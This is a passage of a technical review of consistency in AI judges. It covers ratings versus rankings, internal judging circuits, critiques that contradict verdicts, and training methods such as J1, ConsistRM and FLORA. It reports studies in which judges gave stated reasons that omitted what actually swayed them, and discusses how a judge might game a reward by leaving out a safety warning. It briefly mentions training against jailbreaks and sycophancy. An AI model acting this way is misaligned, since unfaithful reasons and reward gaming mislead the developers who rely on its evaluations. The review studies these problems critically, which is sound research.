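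TrustJudge also changes how comparisons are scored. Suppose a judge gives A a 60% chance of being better when the responses are shown in one order, and gives B an 80% chance in the other. The usual method records a tie because the two orders produce different winners. TrustJudge adds up the probabilities, which gives B 1.2 and A 0.8, so B wins. Wang and colleagues then checked sets of four responses for cycles and for inconsistent ties, where A ties B and B ties C but A does not tie C. For GPT-4o, the share of sets with either fault fell from 11.7% to 2.8%, and the share of comparisons that matched the human-checked result rose from 78.7% to 81.5%.

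### The output stage may distort a stable judgment

With TrustJudge, 15% to 29% of pairs still conflicted. Feldhus and colleagues propose that a model forms one judgment of a response internally, and that the contradictions arise when it converts that judgment into the requested format.

Feldhus and colleagues looked for this internal judgment in five open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. The models performed five tasks: judging the grammar of a sentence, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how positive a Yelp review is, and how helpful a chatbot's response is. For each task, they paired a prompt that deserved a high rating with one that deserved a low rating, then estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference between the two ratings. Gemma-3-12B had about 1.46 million candidate connections on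 the grammar task. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the difference. Researchers call such a small, sufficient set of connections a circuit.

Feldhus and colleagues traced a second circuit for prompts that asked for a label, such as yes or no, instead of a rating from 1 to 5. They call the part that both circuits share the Latent Evaluator. The rest consists of branches that each serve only one format, mostly in the model's last layers. In Gemma-3-12B, they examined 17 attention heads (components that move information between words) on the grammar task. Three belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit.

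The shared part seems fairly specific to judging. When Feldhus and colleagues switched it off, the models could no longer judge, but four of the five usually lost less factual knowledge than when the same number of random components were switched off. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at checking factual claims rose from 81.5% to 84.0% without the shared part, but fell to 48.0% without the random components. Gemma-3-12B was the exception, as its score on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18% without the shared part and to 56% without the random components. Its circuits for judging and for recalling facts therefore appear to overlap.

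The most direct test was a transplant. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the activity of the shared part while a model rated a good text. They then copied that activity into the same model while it labelled a bad one. If the shared part carries the judgment in a form that both formats can use, the label should change from negative to positive. This table gives the percentage of labels that did:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
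|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Chatbot responses | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

\* 26 or fewer pairs.

The transplant worked almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B, but in 11 of the 24 combinations it changed fewer than 10% of labels. Feldhus and colleagues argue that in those cases the judgment is still present but the label branch doesn't use it, especially on the entailment task, where three labels compete. Competition among three labels cannot fully explain the failures, because the transplant changed nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's entailment labels and none of Gemma-3-27B's labels on the grammar task, which has only two options.

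Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge that the activity they copied may have been specific to ratings. As evidence against this, they point out that adding a pattern of activity from the grammar task raised all five models' average ratings on the entailment task to between 4.2 and 5.0. But both tasks used ratings. When the pattern came from yes-or-no prompts instead, Gemma-3-27B's average rating barely changed, from 3.71 to 3.70, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 2.86 to 2.08. Feldhus and colleagues take this failure as a sign that the output branches separate the formats. But the same failure would occur if a model judged differently in each format, so the result does not favour their account.

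The experiments also compare only two ways of judging a single text, not rankings. To rank responses, the model must read a second one, which could change its judgment before it reaches any output branch. The texts were also easy cases, such as five-star and one-star reviews, whereas ratings and rankings conflict most when the responses are close in quality. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that Qwen2.5-7B forms a stable judgment and that a faulty output stage makes its ratings and labels disagree, but weak evidence that this explains why ratings and rankings disagree in general.

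### The criteria may shift with the context

The third explanation is that the problem lies in the judgment itself. Feng and colleagues found that a fixed set of criteria made comparisons more stable, and concluded that judges choose their criteria partly in response to the answers they are comparing. The criteria could also change between formats, as they did with the one-sentence limit in the blue sky example. But Feng and colleagues tested the fixed criteria only on comparisons, so their results don't show whether the criteria bring ratings and rankings closer together.

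An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that differing criteria do not fully explain the disagreement between formats. Three judges assessed factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, with the same criterion named in the rating and ranking prompts. Ratings and rankings still conflicted on 46% to 52% of pairs, and TrustJudge's scoring lowered this to between 38% and 44%. The criterion names were broad, though, so a judge could still have interpreted "helpfulness", for example, differently in each format. The conflict rates are not comparable with the 23% to 37% in the main experiment, because the questions and responses were different and a narrow criterion may produce more ties.

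A judge that writes out its reasoning can apply different criteria each time. Feng and colleagues repeated their test, asking for verdicts without explanations. Agreement between ratings and rankings fell for nine of the 13 judges on easy pairs and rose for nine on hard pairs. DeepSeek-V3's agreement on hard pairs rose from 20.2% to 29.8%, while that of the smaller Qwen3-30B fell from 28.8% to 17.8%. Reasoning may help a judge detect a clear difference, but let a trivial difference decide the verdict when two answers are nearly equal. This is a guess, because the experiment did not examine the explanations.

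Other text in the prompt can also draw a judge's attention to the wrong thing. Feng and colleagues had several copies of one model debate each pair of answers before giving a verdict. With Qwen3-4B, the share of hard pairs whose verdicts conflicted when the answers were swapped rose from 38.6% to 65.1%. In one debate, the first participant wrongly stated that the Chicxulub asteroid impact had produced no tektites, a kind of natural glass. The others accepted this and added more reasons, and the group rejected the better answer.

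### What to fix

If coarse scores are to blame, the remedy is a more precise way of reading scores from the judge, which is the easiest fix to try because the judge itself doesn't change. The developer needs access to the model's probabilities, and Wang and colleagues used only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, which cannot cover every score on a 100-point scale. If a provider doesn't share the probabilities, the developer can average repeated scores instead, though this is slower. The gain can carry over to training. When Wang and colleagues used 100-point averages instead of five-point scores to choose training examples for Llama-3.1-8B, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4o, rose from 20.9% to 24.2%.

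If the output stage causes the disagreement, a developer could train the output branches to express the same judgment in every format without changing the shared part. Feldhus and colleagues suggest such repairs but did not test any. They did read a score directly from the shared part, without training on human labels. By their reported correlations, though, the simpler probability-weighted average matched human scores better in 13 of 15 combinations, so a developer who can already compute that average has little reason to look inside the model. If the internal judgment itself differs between formats, which the failed transplants leave possible, training only the output branches would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

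If the criteria shift between formats, the developer can write one set of criteria for each question and put it in both the rating and ranking prompts. Specific criteria, such as "the answer must be one sentence", should work better than a broad heading because they leave the evaluator less to decide. Whoever writes the criteria also decides which verdict is right. In the blue sky example, a strict one-sentence rule would lower A's rating to match the ranking, while a rule that put vividness first would reverse the ranking to match the ratings.

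## When the critique and the verdict part ways

Once a developer has chosen a rule for comparing them, a program can check whether a rating and a ranking agree. Checking a critique also requires a reader to infer its verdict, and that reader can be wrong. As a result, some apparent contradictions between critiques and verdicts are misreadings, and some real ones go unnoticed.

### Reading a verdict out of a critique

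People are the most reliable at inferring a verdict from its explanation. When Mikhailov and colleagues showed readers the explanations that human annotators had written for their own preferences, the readers correctly inferred the preference from 99% of them. But PRIMEAPE contains more than 200,000 explanations from twelve judges, far too many for people to read.

The natural language inference model that took over most of this work received each explanation along with three statements: A is better, B is better, and both are equally good. It estimated how strongly the explanation implied each statement, and the statement with the highest estimate became the implied verdict.

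This method can fail on simple texts. In one case, Gemini-2.5-Pro compared two lists of selling points for survey software. Its explanation first named Response B as better, then criticised Response A for confusing general benefits of online software with real selling points. The inference model correctly inferred B. When the researchers removed the opening sentence, its estimates for all three statements fell to almost zero and it chose A, although the remaining sentence only criticised A. In Yoruba, the inference model chose A for all 13 human explanations that called Response B the best in every respect, so Mikhailov and colleagues excluded Yoruba from the analysis.

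*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second judge as an auditor. The auditor sees a response, a criterion, the critique and the verdict, and decides whether the critique supports the verdict. If the verdict is that the response meets the criterion, the critique must support every part of it. A fail verdict is supported if the critique identifies one missing part. For scores from 0 to 10, the auditor accepts any score that reasonably summarises the critique, even if it would have chosen a different one.

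An auditor can check a critique of a single response, where there is no choice between A and B. But it knows the verdict before it reads the critique, so it may find support in a vague critique that a reader who didn't know the verdict would call unclear.

### Good arguments for wrong verdicts

The inference model found a verdict in each PRIMEAPE judge's explanations. The table shows how often that verdict matched the judge's stated verdict, and how often it matched the human label. The percentages give equal weight to A, B and ties, so random guessing would score about 33%.

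| Source of explanation | Matches stated verdict | Matches human label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86.9% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.2% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3% | 44.7% |
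| Phi-4-mini | 63.4% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 42.3% |
| Human annotators | 82.7% | 82.7% |

The inference model recovered only 82.7% of the annotators' own preferences, so a judge at 76% may be almost as consistent as a person. The order of the judges is also uncertain. In a small sample, the inference model agreed with human readers on 95% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's explanations but only 54% of Qwen3-32B's, so Qwen3-32B's explanations may simply be harder for the model to interpret. Consistency also doesn't reliably predict agreement with people. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks eighth among the judges for consistency and second for agreement with people.

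Even when a judge's verdicts contradicted the human label, 65.8% of its explanations implied the verdict it gave, compared with 76–77% when its verdicts were correct. The gap may come from the model used to infer verdicts from explanations, because human readers recovered the judge's verdict from 85% of explanations when it was right, no more than when it was wrong. Checking whether critiques matched verdicts would therefore have missed most of these mistakes.

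Explanations for wrong verdicts covered less of the annotators' reasoning (21–23%) than explanations for correct verdicts did (36–39%), but a developer can measure this only with human explanations to compare against. Some of the "wrong" verdicts are also defensible, since a single annotator labelled each comparison. In the survey software example, the annotator preferred Response A for its detail, while Gemini-2.5-Pro reasonably objected that its points were too general.

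### Reasons before or after the verdict

A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the text before it. A critique must therefore come before the verdict to inform it rather than only justify it.

Zhang and colleagues compared putting the verdict first with putting the critique first in eight settings, which combined two judges, two models in training and two subjects. In seven of the eight, critiques supported verdicts more often when the verdict came first. A judge that simply defends what it has already written would produce this pattern. A developer who chose the order by consistency alone would usually put the verdict first, which prevents the critique from affecting it.

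Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models, though it also made the judges more lenient. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. Models trained on verdict-first judgments also tended to do better, which is relevant to whether consistency is a sensible training goal.

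Results from Mikhailov and colleagues also suggest that writing reasons first does not reliably improve a verdict. They used macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights each possible verdict equally. Asking for explanations before verdicts raised the average by 1.4 points when judges assessed five criteria in one answer, but lowered it by 1.5 when they assessed each criterion separately. Much of the gain came from three weak judges that began to give more usable verdicts, while six of the other nine became less accurate.

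### Do the written reasons cause the verdict?

A critique written before the verdict may still have no effect on it, because the model may already favour one answer when it starts to write. A critique is called faithful if it reflects what determined the verdict. *C2-Faith* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from correctness, since a model can reach the right answer and then give plausible reasons that did not influence it.

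*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges' stated reasons reflect what influenced their choices by adding irrelevant labels to answers. In one experiment, one answer was dated 1950 and the other 2025, and then the dates were swapped. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but never mentioned the dates in its reasons. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons on factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

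These reasons don't mention the date, even though it changed the verdict. They may still have contributed to the verdict, because a newer date could have led the judge to notice different strengths in the answer. A consistency audit would not detect the omission, because the stated reasons can still fit the verdict.

A judge's reasons can also change when its verdict does not. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small judges pairs of summaries that were paraphrases of each other, with labels attributing one to a language model and the other to an older method. The labels changed the judges' explanations even when the verdicts stayed the same. The size of the effect is doubtful, because the reported average distance between explanations was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which under the study's own formula would make them close to opposites.

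Tapwal and colleagues tried to tie verdicts to evidence by having judges write notes with quotations for each criterion. The judges could not change these notes and had to base their scores on them alone. When the researchers replaced false labels with true ones, ordinary judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases, while judges with locked notes did so in 5–22%. The judges with locked notes were more stable partly because they often declared ties. Without labels, they called 82–94% of pairs equal, which was usually right for paraphrases but left few preferences to reverse. Editing the notes and seeing whether the scores change would test more directly whether the scores depend on them.

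Training a judge to give good reasons doesn't ensure that its verdicts will follow from them. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a judge only for listing the same reasons as human experts. The judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, even though it wrote the reasons first.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A critique can support a correct verdict and still be poor. To measure this, Wang, Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 to split experts' explanations into separate points. Another model then counted how many of those points appeared in a judge's list of reasons, with each reason matching at most one point.

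One user asked for short advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the experts took to mean characters. The experts preferred Response B, partly because Response A left out the app's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 gave three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini gave none and praised B's emoji and clear labels instead. The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' points. A low match is not always a fault, because a judge may have good reasons that the experts did not write down. One of the four points here, that hashtags don't suit advertisements, is a matter of taste.

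Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that 26% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 44% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge. They argue that judges can often guess correctly because a comparison has only two possible outcomes. In mathematics, where a problem has many possible answers, they rarely found correct answers with invalid reasoning.

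Models are poor at spotting flawed critiques without help. On 49 critiques the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini-2.5-Pro judged 73% correctly and GPT-5-mini 49%. When the models compared each critique's main arguments with those in a human critique, accuracy rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is small, but the gain suggests automatic checks work much better with a human reference.

### What each reward teaches

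Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day and is told 8 grams. A judge writes: "Clear and well organised. However, the usual maximum is 4 grams, and this dose could cause fatal liver damage. Score: 9." A human expert gives the answer 1 out of 10 because of the dose. The table compares this invented judgment with three others under four simplified rewards.

| Judgment | Correct score | Expert's reason | Both | Critique supports score |
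|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the overdose, scores 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifies the overdose, scores 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Praises the clear layout, scores 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrongly calls the answer confusing, scores 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A reward for the correct score discourages both the contradictory judgment and the accurate warning inside it, because every word gets the same credit. The false complaint about confusing writing gets full reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. Training on verdicts alone lowered a judge's match with expert reasons from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

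Rewarding judgments only for giving the expert's reason has the opposite problem. If the four judgments formed one GRPO group, the contradictory judgment would get an advantage of +1, the same as the correct one, so the judge would not learn to lower its score.

To avoid both problems, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the two rewards. Their reward for reasons also depends on the order in which the judge lists them:

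$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct verdict}] \times \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_k P_k m_k.$$

Here $H$ is the set of expert points, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the experts made four points and a judge with the correct verdict lists five reasons, three of which match. The reward is 0.65 if the matches are in places 1, 2 and 5, but only 0.36 if they are in places 3, 4 and 5.

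This reward raised accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger of two judges. The match with expert reasons rose to 37% on the kind of data used in training, but only from 24% to 25% on creative writing. The judge may therefore have learned more about which reasons these experts tend to give than about how to find good reasons in general.

Wang, Wang and colleagues designed a less strict reward. A correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if the critique resembles the human one, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. In the paracetamol example, the false complaint would still earn 1, but the judgment with the right reason would earn more. This helps early in training, when every judgment in a group may have a wrong verdict or a wrong critique, which would make the multiplied reward zero for all of them. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers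 also trained a second model to predict the reward for examples without them.

Hong and colleagues use human explanations without scoring the critique at all. Their method, position-selective self-distillation, runs the same model in two roles. The teacher sees the annotator's explanation $z$ and the student does not. At each of the $T$ words the student writes, training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

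$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far, $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next word, and KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. A wrong choice of criterion can then receive its own correction. In one judgment of a story, the student gave "Originality" an 83% probability as the next criterion. The annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

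The method then discards the 70% of positions where the explanation most reduced the model's uncertainty, or increased it least. Hong and colleagues argue that positions where the teacher becomes more certain encourage the student to memorise particular wording. The larger judge averaged 82.5% on two benchmarks with this step and 80.2% without it, about the same as the 80.3% from training on verdicts alone.

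In the paracetamol example, a teacher given the expert's reason would probably assign less probability to a score of 9. But if the student put nearly all its probability on a 9 and the teacher put as much on a 1, the model's uncertainty would hardly change, and the method might discard that position, which could leave the contradiction in place. Hong and colleagues measured the accuracy of verdicts and the variety of criteria, but not whether critiques supported verdicts.

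A developer without human explanations could reward critiques that pass an audit like the one by Zhang and colleagues. This would penalise the contradictory judgment, but the judge could avoid the penalty by lowering the score or by not mentioning the overdose. If the judge already tended to praise clear answers, training might mostly teach it the omission. Requiring a correct score as well would prevent this, but the false complaint about confusing writing would still receive full reward. A reward for critiques that resemble one another, such as the one in the training method ConsistRM, could also favour that complaint if the judge made it every time.

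## Existing methods that train a model to agree with itself

Training a model to agree with itself predates AI judges and comes from image classification, where most available images had no labels. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone crops or tilts it, so a classifier should give both versions the same label, even if nobody has labelled the photograph. Researchers call training on this principle consistency regularization.

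In its basic form, which *FixMatch* (2020) describes, training compares the classifier's predictions $p$ for two altered copies of an unlabelled image $u$ and minimises the squared difference:

$$\lVert p(\alpha_1(u)) - p(\alpha_2(u)) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are random alterations. A classifier that labelled every picture a dog would also bring this difference to zero, so training includes an ordinary loss on labelled pictures. In FixMatch itself, if the classifier is confident about a lightly altered copy, its prediction becomes the pseudo-label for a heavily altered one. *CLS* (2022) points out that wrong pseudo-labels limit what a model can learn with such methods, a problem called confirmation bias.

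*reWordBench* (2025) applies the same principle to reward models. Its training data consist of responses $y$ with known scores $s$, and a program paraphrases each response to produce $\tilde{y}$. The loss is

$$(r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of consistency. Suppose the known score is 7 and the reward model gives the original 6.5 and the paraphrase 4.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is 0.25 for the error plus 4 for the disagreement. If the model gave both versions 4.5, the disagreement would vanish, but the error would cost 6.25. The known score therefore makes it expensive to agree on a wrong answer. Reward models trained only on paraphrases also became more robust to other changes in their input.

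### From voting to training on the vote

A developer can also sample several answers from a language model and keep the most common one. This voting doesn't change the model, so the developer has to generate several samples each time.

Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) treats the answer that wins the vote as a pseudo-label and rewards every sampled answer that matches it. If six of eight verdicts favour answer A, GRPO gives each of those six an advantage of about +0.6 and each of the other two about −1.7. After enough updates, the judge picks A nearly every time, so a single call can replace the vote. If B was the better answer, though, training has penalised the only two correct verdicts, and the judge may end up making the majority's mistake every time.

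### J1: the same winner in both orders

Whitehouse and colleagues avoid this risk by using pairs whose winner they already know. They built 22,000 of them. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, a model wrote the worse response to a distorted version of the request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was a solution with the wrong final answer. Each training batch contains both orders of every pair, and the consistency reward is

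$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge picks the known winner in both orders,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A judge that always picks the response shown first is right in one of the two orders. An ordinary reward for correct verdicts would give it half the maximum score, but this reward gives it zero. A judge that picks the wrong response in both orders also gets zero, even though its verdicts agree.

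Whitehouse and colleagues tested the rule by comparing two versions of their 8-billion-parameter judge on pairs with checkable answers. Both versions saw each training pair in both orders, but only one had to be right in both orders to earn the reward.

| Result on the test pairs | Reward for each correct verdict | Reward only if correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, original order | 59.2% | 58.4% |
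| Correct, swapped order | 58.4% | 58.2% |
| Correct in both orders | 39.1% | 43.9% |
| Verdict changes after the swap | 36.8% | 28.7% |
| Remainder: wrong in both orders | 24.1% | 27.4% |

The last row is calculated by subtraction from the reported figures. The consistency reward made the judge more predictable, but no better at telling which response was correct. It reduced conflicting verdicts by about 8 points, of which roughly 5 became consistently right and 3 consistently wrong. Accuracy in each order taken alone fell slightly.

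Results on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench were weaker, with conflicts falling only from 27.7% to 26.0%. Before training with the consistency reward, the judge was right on 63.1% of pairs in one order and 51.4% in the other. Afterwards, the figures were 52.3% and 64.6%. The judge may have only switched which position it favored.

A rating judge has no position bias because it reads one response at a time. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one of the same size as the ranking judge, on the same pairs. It gave the correct response the higher score on 53.8% of the checkable pairs and tied on 9.4%. The ranking judge's 43.9% comes from a stricter test, because it had to pick the correct response in both orders. Breaking ties at random would make the rating judge right 58.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the ranking judge in a single order. Neither judge's reward depended on whether it agreed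 with the other.

### ConsistRM: a label from current and past votes

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, dispense with the known winner. Their judge reads two answers, writes a critique and names the better one, and does this eight times for each pair. A verdict $y_j$ is −1 if it favours answer A and +1 if it favours B. The pseudo-label combines the average of the $K = 8$ current verdicts with the average of the pseudo-labels that the same pair received earlier in training:

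$$s_{\text{now}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j, \qquad s_{\text{past}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \hat{y}^{(i)}, \qquad \hat{y}^{(n)} = \operatorname{sgn}(s_{\text{now}} + s_{\text{past}}).$$

The function sgn keeps only the sign. The reward is 1 for a verdict that matches the pseudo-label and −1 for one that contradicts it. If the sum is zero, the pair has no label and its verdicts get no reward.

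Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour A, so $s_{\text{now}}$ is −0.25. If the pair's earlier labels were B, B and A, then $s_{\text{past}}$ is 0.33, the sum is positive and the new label is B. TTRL would have rewarded the five votes for A, but ConsistRM rewards the three for B. The past labels make training less sensitive to sudden changes in the judge's verdicts, but they also make early mistakes harder to correct. When all the past labels are the same, even a unanimous vote the other way only brings the sum to zero, so the label cannot reverse until the judge evaluates the pair again.

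The method also rewards critiques for resembling one another. An embedding model represents each critique's meaning as a list of numbers, which the program uses to measure how similar the critiques are. Those most similar to the rest get an extra 0.1 if their verdict matches the pseudo-label. This bonus is small next to the difference of 2 between matching and contradicting the label, but GRPO divides rewards by their spread. If all eight verdicts match the label and four critiques get the bonus, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Once the judge's verdicts are unanimous, it therefore learns only to make its critiques more alike.

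Liang and colleagues report an average gain of 1.5% over the same kind of reinforcement learning with human labels. Across four base models, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 1.6 points. For one of these models, Qwen3-8B, the average scores on five benchmarks were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 72.5 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 72.2 |
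| ConsistRM without current votes | 72.3 |
| ConsistRM without past votes | 70.4 |

Removing the past votes lowered the judge's score by 3.2 points before rounding, leaving it slightly worse than with no training. Without the critique bonus, the pseudo-labels did about as well as human labels, so for this model the bonus accounts for the pseudo-labels' lead. When the researchers rewarded the less similar critiques instead, a smaller judge's score on JudgeBench fell from 56.1% to 50.6%. The drop was only about 19 pairs, and the same judge improved slightly on another benchmark, so the evidence for rewarding similar critiques is weak.

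ConsistRM also relies on human labels more than it appears to. Before training, Liang and colleagues removed every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label, a step that would be impossible without labels. They report that the pseudo-labels' accuracy rose from 80% to 91.5% during training, but do not distinguish labels the method corrected from labels it withheld. Wrong labels seem to have done little damage, since removing them changed the average score only from 73.5 to 73.3.

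The trained judge also gave the right verdict in both response orders more often, although the training reward never compares the two orders. On RewardBench, a widely used set of response pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate of correct verdicts in both orders was 69.7% before training, 71.4% after training on human labels and 74.2% after training with ConsistRM.

ConsistRM collects every vote with the same ranking prompt, and its bonus compares critiques with each other, not with the verdict. Because it never compares a rating with a ranking, a judge could earn the full reward on every pair and still give the losing response a higher rating.

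### Generating an answer and approving it

A different line of work does connect two kinds of output: a model's answers and its checks of those answers. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) calls a model a generator when it produces an answer and a validator when it checks one. The model is consistent if the validator approves what the generator offered as correct.

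Li and colleagues sometimes ask the generator for a wrong answer, which a consistent validator must reject, because a validator that approved everything would otherwise pass this test. In other tasks, the validator chooses between the generated answer and an alternative, shown in random order. Guessing then produces agreement about half the time. GPT-4 was consistent on 76% of questions and Alpaca-30B, a much weaker open model, on 60%.

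One method is to collect pairs of generator and validator outputs, discard those that disagree, fine-tune the model on the rest, and repeat the process with the fine-tuned model's outputs. With this method, Alpaca-30B's consistency rose to 93%, the quality of its answers improved by 16%, and its accuracy as a validator improved by 6.3%, all without labels. The method assumes that outputs that agree are more likely to be correct.

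Later methods compared scores instead of single answers. They trained the model so that answers the generator gave a high probability also got a high probability of approval from the validator. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is the wrong rule. If the question asks for an example of a noble gas, a good validator should give both helium and oganesson a probability near 1 of being correct. A generator can't give both a probability near 1, because its probabilities for all answers must add up to 1. It will also produce "helium" far more often than "oganesson" because the word is far more common.

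To find the right rule, they imagine a rational agent that is uncertain which answers are correct but never offers an answer that it believes to be wrong. Let $p_V$ be the probability that it assigns to an answer being correct. The probability that it gives this answer is then $p_G = p_V \cdot a$, where $a$ is how often it would choose the answer if it believed the answer correct. Now someone asks the agent for a wrong answer. By the same reasoning, the probability of the same answer is $p_{G'} = (1 - p_V) \cdot b$, where $b$ is how often the agent would choose it if it believed the answer wrong. Dividing one equation by the other gives their theorem:

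$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}} \cdot \frac{b}{a}.$$

Rodriguez and colleagues assume that $b/a$ is close to 1, on the grounds that a common word is common in right and wrong answers alike. The validator's odds should then match the ratio of the two generator probabilities. These invented numbers show the effect:

| Answer | Probability when asked for a noble gas | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio | Implied chance of being correct |
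|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.5 | 0.005 | 100 | 99% |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 99% |
| Hydrogen | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5% |

The generator's raw probability ranks hydrogen, which is not a noble gas, above oganesson, which counts as one. The ratio ranks them correctly.

The assumption about $b/a$ is doubtful. There are seven noble gases but countless wrong answers, so $b$ should be much smaller than $a$. However, if the gap is similar for every answer to a question, it distorts the implied probabilities without changing the order of the answers.

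The training method FLORA needs only the order of the validator's scores. It takes two answers to the same question, treats the one that the validator scores higher as the winner, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the corrected generator scores, $\log p_G - \log p_{G'}$. This moves the generator towards the validator. Where labels exist, FLORA also trains on them and discards pairs that the validator has put in the wrong order. A variant that takes less compute replaces $p_{G'}$ with the probability that the model assigns to the text without the question.

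The table shows results for Gemma-2-9b on a test of how well models follow detailed instructions, such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders. The last column is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher generator score than an incorrect one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The FLORA rows use the variant that uses fewer resources.

| Training | Correlation between generator and validator | Correct answer scores higher |
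|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuning on agreeing examples | 0.01 | 58.7% |
| FLORA without the correction | 0.61 | 78.5% |
| FLORA | 0.63 | 85.1% |

Fine-tuning on agreeing examples, an adaptation of the 2023 method, raised the correlation in five of six combinations of model and task, but in the sixth it almost eliminated the agreement it was supposed to increase. This version keeps an example if both uncorrected scores are above average or both are below, so it discards correct answers with unusual wording. FLORA isn't reliable either. The variant that follows the theorem most closely, by asking for wrong answers, lowered the figure in the last column to 60.8% in a test with only 20 prompts.

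FLORA without the correction raised agreement almost as much as the full method did, but the generator became no better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. This matters for AI judges because a developer who tracked only agreement would have seen little difference between the two versions.

The same problem arises between ratings and rankings. A reward that strictly required rankings to match ratings would penalise a judge for correctly preferring one of two responses that tied on a coarse scale, and training would teach the judge to overlook a real difference. The wrong consistency rule can therefore create errors that neither format had before.

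### Ignoring irrelevant changes to the prompt

The most active recent work trains models to ignore parts of a prompt that should not affect the answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record a model's answer to a clean prompt, such as a factual question, and train the model to give the same answer when the prompt includes a misleading cue, such as the user's mistaken opinion. Another version matches the model's internal activity instead of its words. Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief, and matching the words worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other internal components.

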